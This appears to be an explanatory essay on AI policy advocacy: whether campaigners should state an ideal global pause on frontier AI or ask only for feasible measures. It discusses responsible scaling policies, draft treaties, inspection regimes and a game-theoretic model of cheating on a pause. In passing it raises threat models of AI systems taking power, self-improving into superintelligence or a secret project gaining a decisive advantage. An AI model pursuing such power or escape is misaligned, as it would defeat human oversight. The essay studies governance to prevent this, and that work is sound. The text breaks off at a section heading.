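# Ideal-World Versus Realistic AI Policy: Whether to State What Would Be Best Even When It Is Politically Infeasible

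## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who think advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous disagree about what to say in public when the policy they think best looks politically out of reach. Suppose an advocate is meeting a senator. She believes the safest course would be for every country to stop making general AI systems (those that can be used for almost any task, like the models behind chatbots) more capable until researchers know how to control them. But she expects that governments will never agree to this. She also has a draft bill that would make AI companies report the results of their safety tests, which the senator might well sponsor. She could present the bill without mentioning the halt, open with the halt, or describe both and say which one she is asking for. Colleagues who share her beliefs about the danger would disagree about which she should do.

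The worldwide halt is her ideal policy, the one she thinks would be best if everyone needed to carry it out cooperated. The reporting bill is a feasible policy, meaning that legislators might pass it and officials might enforce it if people push for it. Both labels depend on the speaker. Many people have a different ideal, such as faster AI development, and two advocates with the same ideal can disagree about how feasible it is.

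### Kinds of pause

The ideal most often at issue is a global pause, an enforced worldwide halt to making general AI systems more capable, often with limits on AI chips as well. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) gives one of the fuller descriptions. If everyone shared his views, Karnofsky wrote, the world would stop improving general AI beyond the current state of the art, building more of the hardware that large training runs need, and devising algorithms that would contribute much to such improvement. Work on narrow applications would continue. The halt would include hardware and algorithms because each is a separate source of progress. If governments stopped only the training runs, factories would still make more chips and researchers would still find ways to get more from each one.

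The word "pause" understates this proposal. Karnofsky's pause would end only when it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before the next dangerous step. He thought this sequence of halts and small advances might plausibly take decades. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, described the same idea as "durable, global, effectively enforced, and hardware-inclusive". Removing any one of these features would produce a different policy with different effects.

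A partial pause leaves out some countries, companies or sources of progress. Some governments might halt work while others did not, and researchers would then move to where it was still allowed. Legislators might ban large training runs without restricting chips, algorithms or improvements to finished models. They might also write rules so loose that only the conscientious obeyed them. Karnofsky was sure about a full pause but much less sure about these partial ones.

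A conditional pause is a commitment to stop development only if stated danger signs appear or stated safeguards are missing. It lets developers continue until a test shows that the next step is unsafe, whereas a global pause keeps them stopped until someone shows that it is safe. This difference in the burden of proof makes a conditional pause easier to accept for people who doubt the danger, but weaker against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. When a commenter pressed Christiano on this weakness, he agreed that unknown dangers were a valid worry but answered that nobody can shift the burden of proof by fiat, because governments and companies have to be persuaded first.

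Governments could write a conditional pause into law. Companies have mostly approached the idea through responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which they publish the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. The term comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. Under Anthropic's early policy, as Christiano described it, certain test results required the company to move to a stricter safety level, at which criminals and other non-government groups were to have little chance of stealing the model. The company also had to define the next level before it could build models that went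 beyond the stricter one. Its board could change the policy by approving and publishing a new version, an arrangement Christiano thought much better than nothing but worse than independent oversight. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without being dismissed as extreme. A senator who privately likes the idea of a global pause may still refuse to support it publicly if it falls outside that window. Whether a policy falls inside depends on its details. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one person argued, citing surveys, that a strongly enforced global pause was already inside the public's window, whatever people in the industry might think. Another doubted that this support would extend to a pause on chips, since a pause of more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia, the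 leading maker of AI chips. Both could be right, because they had different pauses in mind.

Political capital is the credibility and goodwill an advocate can use to get a measure through. An advocate's proposals all draw on the same supply, so if the senator decides that our advocate is a crank, the reporting bill suffers along with the halt. A commenter under Christiano's essay called this view the "resource mindset" and thought it was simply wrong about politics, where small useful measures tend to lead to larger ones. The commenter pointed out that once a regulator exists, legislators find it easy to give it more tasks and hard to get rid of it. That is a fair reason to take modest measures when they are available, but it doesn't settle whether people will stop listening to an advocate's other proposals if she opens with a global pause.

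### Four things an advocate can do

"Telling the senator about a global pause" can mean at least four things, and much of the dispute arises because people have different meanings in mind.

She might say, "If all the major powers stopped, and could check that the others had stopped, that would be the safest course." This is a conditional assessment, a claim that something would be best if it were done, without a request that anyone do it. It is unrelated to a conditional pause, which is a policy. She owes the senator her honest belief and some thought about the harm a halt would do even if it worked, but not a bill or a plan for getting China to sign. The remark would take a minute of the meeting and may lower his opinion of her.

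The commenters under Christiano's essay argued over whether even that is too close to a demand. One wanted people to say loudly and publicly that a global pause would cut the risk. Another agreed that a good enough pause would solve the problem but feared a purity test, in which scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy because it would work if a magic button enacted it. The reply was that saying "if this happened, it would solve the problem" endorses nothing, and that a speaker can include it in the same statement as the policy she thinks most likely to work in practice. The reply is plainly correct as a matter of logic, but listeners may not keep the two apart, and a commenter also warned that this was a lot of nuance to get across to the general public. The defender of the distinction then settled for including the sentence in every detailed policy document but not on bumper stickers.

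In an endorsement, she recommends the policy for the world as it is, saying, "I support a treaty to halt this work worldwide, and the United States should start negotiating it now." Some governments will cheat and the next administration may lose interest, so she needs a view of what would happen once real officials were running the treaty. The conditional assessment let her leave that question aside. Her endorsement also goes on the record, and opponents can quote it back at her when she returns with the reporting bill.

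An ask is the specific measure an advocate requests from a lawmaker, a company or the public. For example, an advocate might ask a senator to introduce a resolution this session calling for talks on a worldwide halt. The senator can say yes or no, and will want to know who else supports the resolution, what it commits him to and how anyone would enforce the result. A short meeting rarely has time for more than one or two asks, so asking for the resolution may mean not asking for a reporting bill.

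People often ask for policies they don't think are best. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asking AI companies to pause for six months. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reports that the organisers of a later debate on pausing could not find one person to argue for that proposal. It describes the letter as a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for one of the positions it compromised between. On that account, it would be a serious mistake to infer from the signatures that the signers' ideal policy was a six-month pause.

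The last of the four is a decision about a whole campaign, which the advocate is more likely to announce to her board than to a senator: "Most of this year's money and staff time will go to the treaty." She now owes her donors and allies an estimate of the odds and an account of the work that will go undone. The odds matter most for this kind of decision. If the treaty has one chance in fifty, the conditional assessment is still just as true, but the low odds are a strong reason not to spend the budget on it, unless the stakes are large enough to compensate. People who argue "it will never happen, so don't bring it up" are using a reason against funding the campaign as a reason against mentioning the treaty.

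Someone can do the least demanding of these things without doing the others. Karnofsky described the pause he would want while saying that he had no settled view on whether to prioritise advocating any particular policy, and he worried that people might mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition. A statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to classify. In December 2026 he wrote that if there were a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "we should do it", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). This is a conditional assessment. He put the chances very low, added "but we should try", and described a looser global slowdown as more realistic. "We should try" sounds like an endorsement, at least of the attempt, but it is not yet an ask because it doesn't specify a government or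 a first step.

### Three objections to a pause

The statement "I don't support a pause" is just as ambiguous. In the same October 2023 discussion, a commenter said people mean one of two things by it. Some mean that a pause would be a great policy, better than the one they are pushing, but is unlikely to happen. Others mean that governments would carry it out badly and do harm. The commenter identified the people who press hardest for candour as the campaign group PauseAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. In the commenter's view, they want people to stop keeping quiet about a policy merely because it looks unlikely, but they don't ask anyone to endorse a policy that person rejects in practice.

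People still object to AI policy proposals because they think the policies would do harm. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could raise the risk of AI systems taking over. His objection was to the effects of a pause, so it would apply even if a pause were politically feasible.

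A third position is that even a well-run pause would be wrong. It came up in an exchange at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2026, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, which would be a partial pause in the sense given above. He would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now needed. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, answered that enforcing such a ban would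 take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's remark can be read as a prediction of failure, since few countries would accept that much surveillance. It is more troubling as a warning that success would itself do harm. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) had already separated these two objections, either of which would have been enough for her to oppose a global pause. She thought it unlikely that anyone could establish a pause that did what its supporters wanted. She also thought that a pause, if achieved, would do more harm than good, because the global machinery for enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much.

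Asking what would change an objector's mind distinguishes the three objections. If she would support the pause once assured that every government would sign, her objection is that it won't happen. If she would also need assurance that competent officials would run it as its designers intended, she is worried about the execution. If she would oppose it even then, she thinks the policy itself is wrong.

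The dispute over stating the ideal concerns only the objection that a pause won't happen. Someone who thinks even a well-run pause would be wrong has no preference for one to state or withhold. The worry about bad execution is harder to set aside, because a demand for a global pause may partly succeed. A senator who likes the idea may write a bill that covers American companies but leaves out chips. Christiano thought that halting large training runs in the West without halting new hardware would have ambiguous effects on the risk of catastrophe, since it could push development into laxer countries and speed up later catch-up. So an advocate who calls a global pause infeasible may mean that asking for one will achieve nothing, or that asking might produce a policy worse than none. Only the first reason for holding back rests purely on the odds of success.

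The choice has become pressing in late 2026 because people inside the AI companies are now warning about AI's dangers. In July, staff at several of the companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hendrycks says politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly, which makes it more likely that a senator will ask our advocate outright whether she wants one.

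## The case for saying first what would be best

People who want advocates to start with the ideal policy give three reasons: keeping quiet about it deceives listeners, it stops officials from learning how many of their colleagues agree, and nobody can test or prepare for a plan until someone has written it down. A person could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others, and each would require our advocate to do something different when she meets the senator.

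### Honesty

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), who ran an AI company called Conjecture, made the argument from honesty in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed a halt with politicians, investors and AI safety researchers, and they thought too many of these people reasoned in four steps:

1. Stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) would be great, but it won't happen.
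2. So I will push for something that could happen, though I would prefer a stop.
3. If I voice extreme beliefs or back a hopeless policy, people will take me less seriously on the achievable one.
4. So I will be tactical about what I say, without telling outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour replied that this is still lying. Someone who wants a stop but talks in public mostly about milder measures will predictably lead listeners to think she doesn't want one. They count predictably misleading people as lying, whatever the speaker intends, and they think nobody should lie in public about a serious matter to gain influence. They conclude that anyone who thinks a saner world would stop should say so.

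They complained that people kept telling them most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping. They blamed this on colleagues who praised responsible scaling policies loudly but mentioned their own preference for a stop quietly or not at all, and they named Christiano as "the loudest silence".

The best-known objection came from a commenter who imagined a campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage but asks for $15 because legislators might pass it. The commenter argued that she isn't being dishonest unless she misrepresents her preference elsewhere. This seems right, and it defeats the essay's claim in its broadest form, because asking for less than you want is ordinary politics and most listeners know it. But she would mislead people if she called $20 an extremist demand or told a reporter that she thought $15 was the best wage.

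Part of Leahy and Alfour's complaint was about this kind of conduct. ARC Evals (now METR) had described its scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. In the discussion under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one commenter pointed out that a middle ground can exist alongside better options. Another replied that the phrase loosely suggests that a pause isn't sensible and needs no discussion, and the first then claimed only that it doesn't "strongly imply" this. The second commenter has the stronger argument, because a reader who knew nothing else about ARC Evals would probably take the phrase as a judgment against pausing.

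Other critics objected to the word "lying", which most people don't use for omissions. One said that he takes iron supplements once a week and people who talk to him briefly will assume he doesn't, yet nobody would call him a liar. Alfour replied to this sort of criticism in *On lies and liars*, where he defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He allowed that some lies are justified, such as misleading a murderer about where a friend is hiding, and that people may lie to protect their private lives. His definition is close to the one that the researchers Huppert and Levine use for a broader term, dishonesty. According to the University of Chicago's business school, they define it as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, which includes misleading people and dodging questions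 as well as lying.

It is easier to judge whether silence misleads than whether it counts as lying. Silence misleads when listeners would expect to hear about something if it were true. Nobody expects a stranger to mention that he takes iron supplements, so his silence about them doesn't mislead. But a government that asks a scientist for her overall judgement of what to do about AI would expect her to say so if she thinks AI development should stop altogether. A senator expects less from a lobbyist with a draft bill, since he knows she is there to win support for it.

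The strongest objection to the essay is that some of the people it accuses may not hold the view it says they are hiding. Christiano answered that he had never concealed his views and had often said that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically hard, and that he expected it to need clearer evidence of danger. Another commenter thought that well-run scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%. He could not honestly have signed the sentence Leahy and Alfour wanted everyone to publish, which puts the chance that everyone dies above 10% unless AGI progress stops. A third worried that the demand would turn genuine disagreement into evidence of secret dishonesty. The worry is fair, because outsiders can't tell a person who hides the belief from one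 who lacks it. This is a reason not to accuse named people, but it doesn't undermine the principle that people should say what they believe. Those who do hold the belief can also find it easy to say so. One commenter said he would "absolutely press" a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but saw no need to make everyone say the same.

Several people in the discussion tried to settle the matter by distinguishing what people must say when asked from what they must volunteer. One commenter had interviewed AI policy staff while assessing grants. He thought many of them worried most about AI systems taking power from humans but talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons, which sounded more respectable. He didn't call this lying, since they did believe in the bioweapons risk. He would call it lying if an official asked one of them directly about a takeover and she implied the risk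 was lower than she thought.

Two Senate hearings in 2023 show how hard that line is to apply. At one, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When the researcher Gary Marcus remarked that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world". A commenter on the essay called this a lie of omission, though the senators had just heard Blumenthal read the stronger statement aloud.

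At the other hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, said he didn't know, then recommended audits and tracking of computing supply chains. Commenters on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* disagreed about the answer, though none of them knew for certain what Matheny's view was. One thought "I don't know" was a sensible reply because Peters had mainly asked about timing. Another judged that Matheny was hiding his view rather than lying about it, noting that the question had included the word "apocalyptic" and that earlier witnesses had played down the danger.

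Advocates still have a duty not to mislead, and it covers more than false statements. If the senator asks our advocate whether the reporting bill is what she really wants, she has to say that she would prefer a worldwide halt. She can't change the subject to audits, and she can't describe a halt as unreasonable to make her bill look moderate. The essay's stronger claim, that everyone who favours a halt must say so without being asked, doesn't hold for ordinary campaigners. It does hold for people whom others consult for their whole judgement, such as a government's scientific adviser or an expert witness, because if they don't mention a halt, others will assume they don't favour one.

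This duty has an obvious gap. Officials can only ask about an option they know people favour.

### Common knowledge

Suppose ten officials sit on a committee on AI, and each privately thinks a worldwide halt would be best. Each has heard the other nine argue for safety reports but never for a halt, so she concludes that she is nearly alone. None of them will back a halt in public unless she expects at least three colleagues to join her. So they all keep arguing for safety reports, and each takes this as more evidence that the others don't want a halt. Notes from the meetings would show no support for a halt, even though all ten favour one.

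Telling each of them the truth in private might not help much. If a pollster tells every official in a sealed note that all ten want a halt, each learns that her colleagues agree with her, but not whether they got the same note. They may still believe they are alone, in which case they will keep quiet and leave her exposed if she speaks up. If the pollster reads the result aloud with all ten in the room, each can see the others hear it, which removes that doubt. The result is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

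The officials may also differ in how bold they are. Suppose the boldest will speak after hearing one person publicly call for a halt, the next after hearing two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs to hear ten. If no one outside the group speaks, they all stay silent. If one outside researcher publicly states the ideal, the boldest official speaks, the next has then heard two people and speaks too, and this continues until all ten have spoken. But a small difference in one official can stop this. If the fourth needs to hear five people instead of four, only three officials speak, and the other seven stay silent even though they agree.

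Leahy and Alfour make this argument alongside the one about honesty. They imagined leading organisations stating the belief publicly, followed by lab staff, after which people could coordinate openly on a plan. Alfour later wrote that the dangers of racing are hard to admit mainly because people's true opinions "are not common knowledge", and that each frank statement by a prominent researcher makes it easier for the next one to agree. The argument doesn't depend on accusing anyone of lying, because every official in the example could answer honestly whenever asked.

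Established advocates may also discourage newcomers from speaking openly. The commenter who had interviewed policy staff found that nearly all of them worried about beginners "poisoning the well". Inexperienced campaigners might pitch a licensing scheme to congressional staff, make embarrassing mistakes and leave. Six months later, a serious think tank with a similar proposal would find that the staff already associated the idea with fools. He thought the effect was real, but guessed that the resulting caution was also stopping people from learning what others believed. One person he met did not want a new group to match its message to her own organisation's, because she wanted officials to hear the full range of opinion.

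The argument assumes that the private agreement exists. If only two of the ten officials favour a halt, the committee's silence reflects its members' views fairly accurately. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) offers some evidence that there is more hidden agreement than people think. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that AI systems would improve themselves into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which would wipe everyone out. He thought this could start within three years.

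Soares also reported how readers had responded to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Some members of Congress praised it privately but would not do so in public, which is how the ten officials would behave. Soares acknowledged that most elected officials declined to comment, that cold emails to famous people got few answers, and that many of the endorsements came through personal connections. Some of the private praise may also have been politeness, since a politician risks little by giving it.

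Soares and a friend drew different lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the rules real force. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped to write it, concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who criticised AI regulation as a gift to China or to the biggest companies. He took this to show that they had never understood the danger, because a bill asking for annual reports didn't look like the work of people who expected everyone to die. He conceded that he and his friend could each fit the veto to what they already believed. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were slightly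 undermining their model of what Washington would accept, but still wasn't sure that a bolder SB 1047 would have done better.

In Britain, ControlAI, a campaign group that Alfour works with, tells lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction and asks them to support binding regulation. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, published in February 2026, he reported that the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 had backed its campaign. A commenter replied that by his count only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and that he had looked up what five of those 35 had said about AI and found only one speech on superintelligence. Experts had warned that politicians could not hear such things, but the signatures show that a plain briefing doesn't end the conversation. They are weaker evidence that the signers care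 much about the subject, and weaker still that a law will follow.

The general public may respond differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about various harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. That counts against leading a mass campaign with extinction. It is weaker evidence about a private meeting with a senator, and almost no evidence about how he would respond to a proposed halt, because the trial compared dangers, not policies. Soares's evidence has the same limitation, because his endorsers agreed that the danger was serious, and a person can think that while opposing a worldwide halt. The ten officials are only an illustration unless somebody finds out how many real officials privately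 want the policy.

### Testing the ideal on paper

Publishing the ideal in detail leaves individual advocates with less to do, since a few people can do the writing for everyone. It also makes the ideal easier to attack, which supporters of this approach consider a benefit. Critics can say little about a slogan like "Stop AI worldwide" except that it sounds impossible, but they can dispute the specific numbers in a draft treaty.

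*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is such a draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, some of them under pressure. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones as they left the factories. The coalition would also restrict some research into algorithms, checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a forbidden project.

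Because the draft gives specific numbers, readers can work out what it would do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would forbid anyone to train a new model on that scale. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average half of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach the threshold for the outright ban, but only about two weeks to reach 10²², the threshold for needing approval. A small group could therefore do a run that needed approval without using a monitored site. Whether that matters depends on what a model trained on that scale can do by the time the treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at any given scale to keep improving.

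They also list the drawbacks. The world would give up some beneficial AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the agreement would create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They concede that the political will does not yet exist and offer the full agreement as an "end goal". One appendix sets out stages for reaching it gradually from today's conditions, and another suggests steps that people could take immediately. Stating the ideal therefore doesn't require demanding all of it now.

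Timing is part of the case for writing a plan now. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to get harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and AI systems speed up AI research. If a disaster alarms leaders, they may have little time to negotiate and will probably use whatever draft exists. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the economist Milton Friedman for the same idea, that political change comes in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready.

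The most detailed such plan so far is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically might. Some of them try to cheat, so Plan A falls a little short of an ideal policy. *AI 2040* also includes a longer shutdown, Plan S, which the group thinks might be even better. Officials do sometimes read such scenarios. Vice President Vance read the group's earlier one, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

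In Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then let AI advance under a shared limit. In 2035 they pause with AI at the level of top human experts, and they spend the next five years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposal by spelling out how it might work in practice.

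Readers began scrutinizing Plan A as soon as they had the text. One complained that it did too little to stop researchers from publishing a far more efficient learning algorithm. Once one was published, he argued, no treaty on data centres would help. He wanted to restrict who could share such knowledge and to station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan already tried to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader objected to the proposed restrictions because if both governments learned of the algorithm and kept it secret, either could run it without the other knowing.

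The most exact test so far is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), in which Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals would keep honouring a pause while their computing power grew. Suppose the follower is six months behind when both stop. If it secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But in the model, total computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that cheats after one year therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years catches up in 5.7, which gives the leader less than half as long to react even though its lead looks the same.

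Inspectors can deter cheating if they are likely enough to find it before the follower catches up. As that period shrinks they have to look harder, and looking costs money. In Gan's example, honouring the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating undetected is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. If the chance of getting caught in time is *p*, cheating pays on average 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32%. So moderately good inspections are enough. The countries will pay for them only while they cost less than the 1.5 that each gains by avoiding the race. At the costs Gan assumed, this requires a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months, and the pause drops below that in month 18.9. Changing the assumptions moves the date a good deal:

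| Change to Gan's example | Both sides keep the pause until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

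Gan presents this as a test that Plan A has to pass, but his example is a three-year pause and Plan A's lasts five. Under the same formula, catch-up time falls to a little over one month by the end of the fifth year. For both countries to keep paying for monitoring, it would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers still can't make stronger systems safe, and a longer pause would shorten the time to react even more.

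These months are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. When he used the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the agreement held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone.

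Gan's model also treats the leader as beaten once the follower's systems surpass the leader's frozen ones. Plan A focuses on a later danger, that a secret project sets off runaway self-improvement and gains a decisive advantage. It estimates that this would take more than a decade with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss. Even in Gan's example, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the top-expert level before a follower that has cheated from the beginning. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether a temporary lead is enough to do serious harm, which military planners could study.

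The results also bear on what the ideal policy should include. Of the physical and strategic inputs Gan varied one at a time, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring changed the date most. Karnofsky's halt on new hardware would slow that growth directly. Plan A lets computing power keep growing and relies on inspections, so its advocates need a credible estimate of what inspections will cost by the fifth year.

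## The case for asking only for what can be won

Somebody can draft a treaty for a worldwide halt and estimate the cost of its inspections without our advocate mentioning it to the senator. Many people who share her fears think she shouldn't mention it. They expect that doing so would make him less likely to sponsor her reporting bill and wouldn't make a halt more likely.

People can hold this view while thinking the danger is enormous. In one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of evhub's Comments + Replies*), Hubinger put the chance of doom at around 80% and called global stops and pauses "basically unworkable". When a critic suggested that AI companies kept going for the profits, Hubinger answered that "the actual tradeoff is the probability of success". He wrote that he would campaign for a six-month pause if he thought that would reduce the risk more.

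### How an advocate loses goodwill

An advocate can lose some kinds of goodwill just by mentioning a halt, and other kinds only by asking for one. The term "political capital" compares these losses to spending money, which doesn't explain how they happen.

The most familiar risk of making an infeasible proposal is losing credibility on other subjects. A senator's staff hear about dozens of bills in fields they don't know. They can't check our advocate's claims about AI models, so they look at who agrees with her and whether she seems to have good judgement. One absurd-sounding proposal can therefore make them doubt the reporting bill too. In an online discussion of this problem, one commenter complained that AI safety advocates rely too much on the image of the Overton window. The commenter argued that because nobody closes a window by accident while trying to open it, advocates who use this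 image tend to forget that a radical proposal can make officials less receptive.

Another participant had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none of them complained about radical ideas. The nearest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for instance because a particular committee had to approve it first. The poll was informal, and policymakers may be too polite to tell an advocate that her ideas are absurd, but it is more direct evidence than anyone offered on the other side. The first commenter replied that radical proposals and ignorance of procedure go together, because a new agency to license AI training is harder to set up and explain than a small change to an export-control law, and so gives an advocate more chances to look ignorant. That is a good point about specific requests, but it has little force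 against a conditional assessment. Someone who says only that a worldwide halt would be safest hasn't proposed a procedure that she could get wrong, though she may still strike the senator as odd.

Opponents can also quote the ideal against the modest bill. One commenter, who was glad that PauseAI existed, still saw a drawback in saying "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate". A lobbyist can drop the second half and tell the senator that the people behind the reporting bill want to destroy America's main technological advantage, or that they want to bomb data centres. The bombing charge comes from a 2023 article for *Time*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Any serious plan for a global halt has to deal with countries that refuse to comply, so it will probably contain a similar sentence.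 Such detail lets critics test the plan, but it also gives lobbyists more to quote. A conditional assessment is only slightly safer, because opponents can quote it without the condition.

Staying silent about a halt to AI may not protect a moderate much. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, by a critic who doubts some of the premises behind the fear of AI, describes one coalition that wants either heavy regulation or a forced halt, and says most of its members see the halt as desirable but impractical. A moderate's silence gains her nothing with a critic who already assumes she wants a halt. But a signed statement that she wants one is more useful to a lobbyist than a guess about her beliefs, particularly with a senator who hasn't made up his mind.

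Moderate politicians may condemn an ideal policy once it is proposed publicly, because doing so is useful to them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, the large computing sites that companies need to train advanced AI. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht predicted that lawmakers who wanted some AI regulation would attack the moratorium, since this was the easiest way to reassure donors that they weren't hostile to technology. According to Leicht, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours, in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First". A senator who has publicly said such things will find it awkward to support a halt later, even if the evidence of danger gets stronger. A remark in a private meeting doesn't create this problem,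 because it doesn't give him a bill or a prominent campaign to condemn.

Time and money are easier to count, and advocates spend them almost entirely on asks and campaigns. The commenter who disliked the window image cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example of how small measures lead to larger ones. The order gave officials the authority to collect information about the most powerful models, and experience in using that authority. The commenter thought "a 2% shot" at the policy that would really work made sense only if there was no time to build on smaller ones. With five years left, the commenter thought, advocates would do better to win a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that small wins can be lost too, especially when they depend on one president's order.

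An advocate may also seem to have cried wolf. Suppose the senator thinks she is equally likely to be a good forecaster or an alarmist whose warnings mean nothing. She tells him there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster within three years, and none happens. His confidence that she is a good forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 47%, since a good forecaster who says 10% expects no disaster nine times out of ten. If she had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. Few listeners do this calculation, and many will remember only that she predicted a disaster.

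Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its scaling policy, raised a related worry in 2026 about a company that stops development on its own. He expected a long period in which companies could not make a good case that the risk was low but nobody could make a compelling case that it was high, and he thought most people would see a company that stopped alone during that period as crying wolf. Anthropic had already faced something similar with one kind of risk. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

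This danger comes from our advocate's forecast, so she can't avoid it by keeping quiet about the halt. She would run the same risk if she urged the senator to pass a reporting bill on the grounds that AI may kill everyone by 2029.

### The purity test

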